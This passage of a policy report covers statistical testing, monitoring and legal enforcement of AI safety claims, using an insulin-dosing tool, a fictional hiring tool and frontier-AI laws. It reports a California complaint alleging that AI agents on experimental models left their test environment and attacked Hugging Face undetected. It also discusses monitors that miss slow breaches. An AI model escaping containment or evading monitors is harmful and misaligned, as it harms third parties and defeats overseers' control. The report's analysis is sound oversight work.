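Kwon and colleagues then added a filter between the policy and the patient. The filter forecasts blood sugar for each of the policy's highest-ranked actions and makes an action less likely if the forecast falls outside a safe range. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The table shows how much the filter increased time in range for new patients, in percentage points. CPO and PPO-Lag are two of the stronger algorithms.

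| Type of diabetes | CPO | PPO-Lag | All eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 4.7 | 8.1 | −0.2 to 8.1 |
| Type 2, with pump | 13.5 | 14.2 | 2.0 to 14.2 |
| Type 2, without pump | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 to 11.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 13–14% therefore applies only to these two algorithms in one of the three patient groups. In patients without a pump, the filter made blood sugar more variable under three algorithms. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did harm, because large correction doses caused low blood sugar, the filter responded with carbohydrates, and blood sugar swung back up.

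The filter has its own guarantee. It rejects forecasts below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the danger threshold of 70. If the forecast is no more than 10 too high with probability 1 − α, an action that passes keeps the patient at or above 70 with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the forecast rather than the policy, and the forecast can also be wrong about a new patient or an unannounced meal. The filter as implemented is also weaker than the one in the proof, because it only discourages risky actions and stops checking forecasts when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, where a wrong dose matters most.

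### Testing one version after another

The obvious response to change is to test each new version, but every test is another chance for a bad version to pass. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the tolerance, and each independent test has an error allowance of 5%:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This is the worst case, because only versions right at the limit use up the full allowance. If the tolerance is 1% and each test requires 299 cases without a failure, a version that fails 2% of the time has about a 0.24% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of twenty such versions passes is less than 5%.

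deVadoss compares three rules for setting the allowance when a deployer returns for test after test:

- **Halving** gives the first test half of the total allowance, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. With a total of 5%, the tests get 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. The sum never exceeds 5%, so neither does the chance that any bad version ever passes.
- **Fixed reset** gives every test the full 5%. deVadoss describes it as common practice.
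- **Alpha-investing** treats the allowance as a budget. With a budget of 0.05, a deployer may run a test with an allowance of 2%. If the version fails, the budget falls by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02, and if it passes, the budget grows by up to 0.05. The rule limits, roughly, the share of passes that are false.

One simulation ran 24 tests in a row, each with 400 cases and a tolerance of 5%. On average, 70% of the versions were acceptable, with a 2% failure rate, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

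| Rule | At least one false pass in 24 tests | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving protects the public best but soon blocks nearly every good version too, largely because deVadoss keeps the audit at 400 cases. Halving is more practical if the auditor can enlarge the audit. At a tolerance of 1%, each halving adds about 69 cases to the minimum failure-free test, so the tenth test needs 988 cases and the twentieth needs 1,678. A version also needs a lower failure rate to have a good chance of passing a longer test without a failure.

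Alpha-investing looks worse than fixed reset in this simulation, and a slightly larger share of its passes were false. It does better when a developer keeps submitting bad versions. If every version is unacceptable, alpha-investing keeps the expected number of false passes at or below 0.05 over the whole series, whereas fixed reset can produce one for every 20 tests. A regulator that can't tell careful developers from careless ones therefore has a good reason to prefer alpha-investing to fixed reset. For a product that could kill people, halving with larger audits seems better.

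A company could escape any of these rules by registering one product as several, each with a fresh allowance. deVadoss suggests giving the whole firm one allowance to divide among its products as it likes. The regulator would then need to know which products belong to which firm.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have long required companies to report significant changes, which is slow for software that improves with new data. The FDA now lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and the method for developing, validating and introducing them. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) adds that the method covers data management, retraining, performance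 evaluation and update procedures.

If a change follows the approved plan, the company can introduce it without another application. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it.

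In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product similar to the insulin calculator, along with its change control plan (FDA, 2025). The product, DBLG2, is a phone app from the French company Diabeloop for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. It calculates an insulin dose every five minutes and has a self-learning module that adjusts its settings to the patient's history. If automatic control stops working, the pump goes back to a pre-programmed pattern of insulin.

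Diabeloop's co-founder, quoted by Indian Pharma Post, says the plan covers connecting new pumps and glucose monitors, though the clearance letter does not describe the plan's contents. The device that FDA cleared already included the self-learning module. A safety claim about such a device must cover how it learns, because its settings differ from patient to patient and from month to month.

Other plans allow changes to the trained model itself. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes one for software that identifies sleep stages from brain signals. *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) reports a September 2026 clearance under which the models behind a heart-scan tool can improve within set bounds.

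These plans are a sensible compromise between freezing a product and letting its maker change it freely. But a plan that tests every update at the same 5% allowance has the weakness of fixed reset. A plan could avoid this by setting a total allowance for all the updates it covers.

The FDA has not yet settled its approach to generative AI, whose outputs are harder to specify in advance. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). In October, AI guidance was among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026).

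The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count. A hospital or employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

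The European version protects the public less than the American one where providers assess their own systems, as they do for hiring and credit tools. The FDA reviews a change control plan before the product goes on sale. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool also decides which future changes to write into the file, and an authority may not look at the file until something goes wrong. Like the duties in Article 9, these European rules do not apply yet.

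deVadoss would treat any change to a system's version, prompts, tools or limits as a substantial modification. This is easy to check, because a hash of the files shows whether anything is different, but a correction to a spelling mistake would then require a new audit. Approving a class of minor changes in advance would avoid that.

Vehicle rules rely more on reports from the road. UN Regulation 157, on motorway lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents involving the system and report critical ones to the approval authority. A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires them to check whether a software update affects an approved system and, if it does, to return to the authority before releasing the update. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the statement of safety principles.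 The full British scheme has not started, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

### Watching without raising false alarms

A deployer could repeat the auditor's test every week, but false alarms would add up just as false passes do. Newer methods avoid this problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that they remain valid no matter when someone stops testing, so a monitor can check the results after every case.

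One such method works like a bet against the system. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and the deployer particularly wants to notice a rise to 6%. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each case:

- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02 = 3.
- After a success, it multiplies the score by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96.

If the true failure rate is 2%, the score does not grow on average, because its expected multiplier per case is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.94/0.98 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The deployer can therefore raise the alarm at 20, which three failures in a row at the start would trigger. If the failure rate is 6% from the beginning, the alarm takes about 127 cases on average.

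This limits false alarms but not missed breaches. In this simple version, a long good record pushes the score far below 1, and the monitor then takes longer to detect that the system has got worse. deVadoss simulated a monitor with a tolerance of 5%. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 more cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, it raised an alarm in just 45% of runs during the remaining 1,000 cases. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a system still meets its limit, unless someone has worked out how quickly the monitor would detect a breach.

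Not every change is harmful, and people would soon ignore alarms that went off for each one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore compares a model's average error since release with its error under the original conditions, and raises an alarm only if the increase is too large. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) similarly ignores the overall level of defaults when monitoring a credit model, because a recession can raise defaults everywhere while the model still ranks borrowers correctly. This lets a lender tell whether its model or the economy has changed. But if the harm criterion limits the number of defaults, the lender has to monitor the overall level as well.

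Late outcomes are harder to deal with. A borrower may default two years after the bank approves the loan, and by then the bank may have approved thousands more with the same faulty model. Early signs such as missed payments help only if they still predict defaults as they used to.

A system can also change the outcomes it predicts. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an effective model should do this. If doctors act on a correct warning and the patient stays well, a simple monitor counts the warning as a false prediction.

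### When a claim should end

Monitoring can miss slow changes, which is a good reason for the expiry date in deVadoss's conformance claims. Once a claim expires, the deployer must switch to the fallback. Aviation and drug regulation have comparable rules. An American airworthiness certificate stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly, and regulators can withdraw a drug that received accelerated approval if later trials fail.

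deVadoss writes that the AI Act contains no expiry, but this is only partly right. Where an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Most providers of hiring and credit tools assess themselves and receive no such certificate, so his criticism is fair for them. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale but does not specify how quickly the monitoring must detect a problem.

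Safety claims that expire sooner rest on fresher evidence but require more tests. A claim that expires every three months needs 20 tests in five years. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system that is always at the limit, the chance of at least one false pass is again 64%. Where failures show up quickly, as they do with insulin, a long expiry period with a sensitive monitor would often be better. A fixed expiry date matters more in hiring, where hardly anyone learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well.

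### The cost of switching off

Withdrawing a system prevents its failures, but the fallback also has costs. Suppose the system now fails in a share p₁ of cases, the fallback fails in a smaller share p_f, and using the fallback costs f per case, measured in units of one failure. deVadoss shows that switching off is worthwhile only if

f < p₁ − p_f

Suppose a dosing tool starts to fail after 8% of meals, while nurses who calculate doses by hand make a harmful error after 1%. Over 1,000 meals, switching to the nurses prevents 70 failures. If the hospital values preventing each failure at $1,000, the switch is worthwhile if the nurses' time costs less than $70 a meal. At $100 a meal, the hospital would spend $100,000 to prevent $70,000 of harm, but a regulator that counts only failures would still record an improvement.

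deVadoss simulated 2,000 cases at a time, with the failure rate rising halfway through. The fallback failed 1% of the time and took over when the monitor raised an alarm.

| Failure rate after the change | Cost of fallback per case | Failures: no monitor / monitor | Total loss: no monitor / monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.06 | 100.2 / 84.1 | 100.2 / 97.9 |
| 8% | 0.08 | 100.2 / 84.1 | 100.2 / 102.5 |
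| 20% | 0.15 | 219.9 / 40.6 | 219.9 / 182.2 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 219.9 / 40.6 | 219.9 / 229.4 |

The monitor reduces failures in every row but raises the total loss in the second and fourth rows, where the loss from the fallback exceeds the crossing points of 0.07 and 0.19.

The cost f is partly a value judgment, because it puts nurses' time and patients' injuries into the same unit, a step that critics of cost-benefit analysis reject. Under Britain's ALARP test, a hospital would probably have to use the nurses even at $100 a meal, because a cost 43% above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The deployer knows f best and has a reason to exaggerate it, since withdrawal usually costs the deployer money. deVadoss would make deployers disclose the figure, and a regulator would need some way to check it.

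Counts of AI incidents can mislead even more when they leave out the failures of whatever replaces the AI system. If a regulator took Waymo's cars off the road, crashes involving those cars would fall to zero, but passengers would go back to human drivers, who crash more often.

Deployers can often limit the cost of withdrawing a system by withdrawing it only where it does badly. The dosing tool fails after 1% of ordinary meals and 6% of meals following exercise, so if three meals in ten now follow exercise, its overall failure rate is 2.5%, above the 2% tolerance. If the fallback fails 1% of the time and costs 0.03 per meal, on a scale where one failure costs 1, replacing the tool completely would cost twice as much as the harm it prevented. Using the fallback only after exercise would prevent 0.05 failures per such meal at a cost of 0.03, and would lower the overall rate to 1%.

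## How can a safety claim be enforced in law?

A company has little commercial reason to withdraw a system that earns money, even if its safety claim is false, so someone needs the legal power to force a withdrawal. Regulators can refuse approval, fine a company that breaks a safety law, or punish a misleading claim, and injured people can sue. Each route starts from a different event and requires different proof.

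| Route | What triggers it | Who has to prove what | Sanction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A plan to sell | Developer: the product is safe enough | No sale | Long for medical devices |
| EU conformity assessment | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Provider documents compliance; an authority has to establish a breach | Withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None yet for hiring or credit tools |
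| Deception law | A misleading claim | Authority: the claim is false or lacks adequate support | A binding order, sometimes penalties | Several settlements, mostly without fines |
| Duty to follow a published framework | A broken promise or missing report | State attorney general: the developer broke the law or its own framework | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states | Under a year old |
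| Liability | An injury or loss | Injured person: a defect or fault caused the harm | Compensation | Long for ordinary products, short for AI |

The maker of Sift, a fictional hiring tool, advertises that the tool wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants, but the true figure is 6%. The maker based the claim on a test of 50 qualified applicants, of whom Sift rejected one. That result shows only that the rate is below 9.1%, with 95% confidence by the exact binomial bound.

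The burden of proof matters a great deal for a claim like this. Suppose somebody tests a hiring tool on 200 more applicants known to be qualified:

| Wrong rejections out of 200 | What the test shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 2% |
| 1 to 7 | Neither that the rate is below 2% nor that it is above |
| 8 or more | The rate is above 2% |

Courts do not apply a fixed confidence level, but if a result falls in the middle row, whoever has to prove their case is likely to lose. Sift would make at least eight wrong rejections about 92% of the time. A tool with a true rate of 3% would fall in the middle row about three times in four, and in those cases its maker could not support the 2% claim and a regulator could not refute it.

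### Approval before sale

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell most medical devices that pose more than a low risk. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, in which the maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices get the lighter 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA keeps the product off the market without having to prove that it would hurt anyone.

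Authorisation does not guarantee that a device works. In 2025, researchers reported in JAMA Health Forum that makers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by late 2024, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean that monitoring worked, but recalls so soon after authorisation suggest that the review missed some problems.

No agency in the United States or the EU has to approve a hiring tool before sale, so premarket approval would not apply to Sift. If approval were required, an examiner would see that the 2% claim rests on one error in 50 cases and would refuse it without testing the tool.

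Congress is now considering something similar for the most advanced AI models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two bills from the House of Representatives. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

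- **MONITOR** would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs) for the testing.
- **FRONTIER**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **SAFE AI**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, which could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

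SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

Under MONITOR, a developer could not release a model without approval, so doubt would usually work against the developer. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July, as PolicyRisk summarises it, would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil penalties of up to $10 million for defying the order. The government would have to establish the danger first, so doubt would favour the developer. Clean tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, so nearly every result for a claim that a model has none falls in the middle row of the table above. A strict approval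 rule could therefore block every advanced model, while the government might be unable to meet a strict test for an emergency order until the harm had begun.

Earlier proposals show how quickly opinion in Congress has moved. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required government testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block releases. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

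Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be among the new majority's priorities. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 and 11 more votes respectively. Trump might not veto MONITOR, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what his administration already does.

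### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring, credit or education tool assesses its own system. It prepares technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, without needing anyone outside the company to review the evidence first. It then adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

Some systems need an outside check. A provider of face recognition or another biometric system may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an assessment by a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's quality system. AI in medical devices follows the procedure in medical device law, which usually involves a notified body too.

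Authorities can still challenge a system that has a certificate or a CE mark. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, but an authority can rebut that presumption if it finds a specific failure. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 15 is the most useful provision for Sift. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it, so Sift's maker would have to put a figure in writing. An authority could then demand the test records and find that they cover only 50 cases. A confirmed breach would carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Misleading the authority during its inquiry carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million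 or 1% of turnover.

However, the authority has to open the file first, and an applicant rejected by Sift is unlikely to know enough to complain. This route is also not available yet, because the duties for hiring and credit tools start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its duties start generally stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, which gives Sift's maker a reason to launch early and change little.

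The rules for general-purpose models are further ahead. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that provide these models, evaluate the models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine the companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act without waiting for a national authority, and it can hire independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers are only four months old, so there is no record to judge them by. They would not cover Sift's false claim even if Sift ran on a general-purpose model, because the claim is about the hiring tool, not the underlying model.

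### Punishing a false claim

Regulators can enforce deception law without agreeing on how safe a product should be. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It does not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can win by showing the company's evidence was inadequate, even if nobody knows the system's true error rate.

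This would be the easiest way to act against Sift's maker. The FTC would ask for the evidence, find that it consisted of one error in 50 cases, and point out that this gave the maker no basis for promising 2%. A rival suing under the federal false advertising law would usually have to prove that the claim was false, which would require a test like the one with 200 applicants.

The FTC used this approach against IntelliVision, whose face-recognition software was used in home security systems. IntelliVision advertised the software as free of gender and racial bias and said it had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images, and lacked adequate evidence for its claim about bias. The final order, issued in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without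 competent and reliable testing. The company paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Each violation of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000.

Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. The state attorney general's investigation found that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate. To support the figure with 95% confidence, someone who understood the patients' records would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain what its advertised measures mean and how it calculates them.

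A later case resembles Sift even more closely. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent tests had shown it to be 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss when half the texts come from AI. The company had developed the tool mainly on academic writing, so part of the problem was that it advertised the result for the wrong kind of text. The FTC finalized its order that August, again without a fine.

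The new administration has been less supportive of some other AI cases. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Unlike the Workado case, which concerned a seller's claims about its tool, the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with one, so the cancellation does not show that the agency has lost interest in false accuracy figures.

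The newest cases concern assurances made in words. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta as their template (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In November, California filed its own suit over a July cyberattack in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

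The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. No court has heard OpenAI's defence or ruled on these allegations. "Constant oversight" is easier to test than "strict control", because one substantial gap in monitoring would refute it, whereas a judge would have to decide how strict the control has to be.

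Even a strong deception case can begin only if somebody notices the claim. An employer that buys Sift never meets the good applicants it rejects, and those applicants don't see the sales brochure. Regulators found the claims by Pieces and Workado in the companies' advertising. A claim made privately to one large customer would be much harder to find.

### Holding developers to their own frameworks

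California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the framework requirement in Illinois takes effect in January 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Regulators can then learn which practices work before making any compulsory.

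Morrison Foerster (2025) list what a developer can be fined for in California: failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
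|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three states require companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. The laws' main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. Courts must also match the fine to the severity of the violation, and may set it well below the maximum.

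In each state, the attorney general brings the case. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith. A developer that sincerely believed a poorly supported safety claim might therefore avoid liability, although the same claim about an ordinary product could break the FTC's rules.

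The first public test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, concerns a commitment that OpenAI set for itself. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits the company to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges at least three violations.

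OpenAI says it is confident that it complies and points to assessments under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. If a court agreed with the group, the maximum fine would be $3 million if it counted each model as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. Only the attorney general can take the question to court. The front page of California's November complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law can also punish breaches of other statutes.

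OpenAI's promise was specific enough that The Midas Project could make its accusation by reading published documents. The main objection to this route is that companies choose the rules and the law only makes them follow through, as Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

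All three states let developers follow an equivalent federal standard if one appears, but in California and New York this covers only incident reporting. The Illinois option is broader but has stricter conditions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, Illinois accepts only a federal standard that requires outside audits at least as rigorous as its own, so a voluntary federal review would not qualify. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it also breaks Illinois law.

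None of this applies to Sift, because these laws cover only catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

### Suing after the harm

Unlike the other routes, a lawsuit does not depend on an official deciding to act, but the injured person usually has to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the developer understands. The EU's new product liability directive tries to correct this. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

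An injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Suppose a patient ends up in hospital with low blood sugar after following a dosing app:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her glucose readings and the doses the app recommended.
2. The court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
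3. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also does so if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, and good test records would make that much easier. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to collect evidence early.

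This route would not cover Sift either, because the directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job opportunity or discrimination on its own. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made other claims easier to prove.

In the United States, a rejected applicant could sue under discrimination law only if Sift's mistakes fell more heavily on a protected group. If Sift wrongly rejects 6% of qualified people in every group, its false claim is irrelevant to such a case. Applicants can sue the software's maker as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's software sued Workday itself. A federal court in California let the case go ahead in 2024 on the theory that the company acted as the employers'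 agent, and in 2025 provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to cover other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Employers that bought Sift have a simpler claim. If the contract promised an error rate of at most 2%, Sift's maker broke the contract. But the employers would have to prove the true error rate and show how much money they lost by not hiring good applicants, and software contracts often cap damages.

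Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI proposal would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would help people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages.

### Should certification protect a company from lawsuits?

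California's SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), gives audited companies very little protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself make a company liable. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases.

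Supporters of a stronger liability shield have a good argument about incentives. An audit costs money and creates a record of every weakness the auditor finds. If a patient later sues, her lawyer can use that record to show that the developer knew about the danger, so a cautious legal department may advise against a voluntary audit. A shield would give the company legal protection in return for the audit. It would also protect a developer that did everything experts recommended at the time from being judged in hindsight by a jury. Small companies could benefit most, because they cannot afford to fight a long case even if they would win.

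The main argument against a liability shield is that it removes the reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million and would prevent $5 million in expected injuries, but the standard does not mention it. A developer liable for the injuries would take the precaution, but one with a complete shield would save $2 million by leaving it out, and patients would bear the $5 million. A shield also makes a lenient certificate more valuable to companies, which would choose and pay the organisations that issue certificates.

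Medical device law offers a compromise by protecting manufacturers from some lawsuits if regulators have reviewed the device thoroughly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused this protection to a device that the FDA had cleared only as similar to an older one. The distinction makes sense because the FDA had not examined whether the device in *Lohr* was safe in itself. But even full approval can miss dangers, and patients injured as a result may get no compensation.

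A review under SB 813 would be closer to the lighter kind, because the company picks and pays the verifier, nobody routinely repeats the verifier's tests, and the standards do not exist yet. For now, it is better to keep the audit as evidence that a court can weigh. If verification becomes more reliable, a legislature could let a certificate create a presumption of reasonable care, limited to the version, harm and operating conditions that the verifier tested. An injured person could still rebut the presumption, and a developer that had hidden evidence would lose it. A certificate for Sift's overall error rate would be no defence to a claim that it discriminates against older applicants, since the verifier had not tested for that.

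### Which routes reward vague claims?

Sift's maker got into trouble because it gave a number. If it had called Sift "highly accurate", the FTC would have had a much weaker case, because American law treats vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. The employers would also have had no 2% promise to enforce. Pieces still has a similar choice, because its settlement requires it to explain the measures it advertises but does not require it to advertise any.

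Framework laws create a worse version of the same problem. OpenAI promised a tier for each danger, so an outsider could see that the tiers were missing. A company that promised only to "consider relevant risks before release" could do far less and be almost impossible to prosecute. Each precise commitment exposes a company to a possible $1 million fine and brings it no legal benefit. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but it will generate less if lawyers remove every testable sentence from the next version of each framework. States could reduce this effect by specifying which measurements every framework must contain, even if they let companies set the tolerances.

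Approval before sale rewards precise claims when the regulator decides what the company has to measure. A glucose-sensor maker cannot avoid the FDA's 85% limit by describing its readings as dependable. Vague wording also gives companies little protection from product liability, since European courts ask how safe people are entitled to expect a product to be. A maker cannot lower that expectation much by saying nothing, but a precise promise can raise it, so companies still have some reason to keep numbers out of their advertising.

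The AI Act partly solves the problem by making providers of high-risk systems declare an accuracy figure. But it lets them choose the measure and does not require a confidence level, so Sift's maker could formally comply by reporting "98% accuracy in testing" without mentioning the 50 cases. A better rule would prescribe the harm measure and require providers to report the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence, along with the people and jobs tested. A false entry could then be punished under deception law, and a company could not avoid liability by leaving the entry blank.

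Under such a rule, Sift's maker could use its one error in 50 to claim an error rate of at most 9.1%, and no lower. To advertise 2%, it would need to test at least 149 qualified applicants with no wrong rejections. A tool with Sift's true error rate would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of passing that test.
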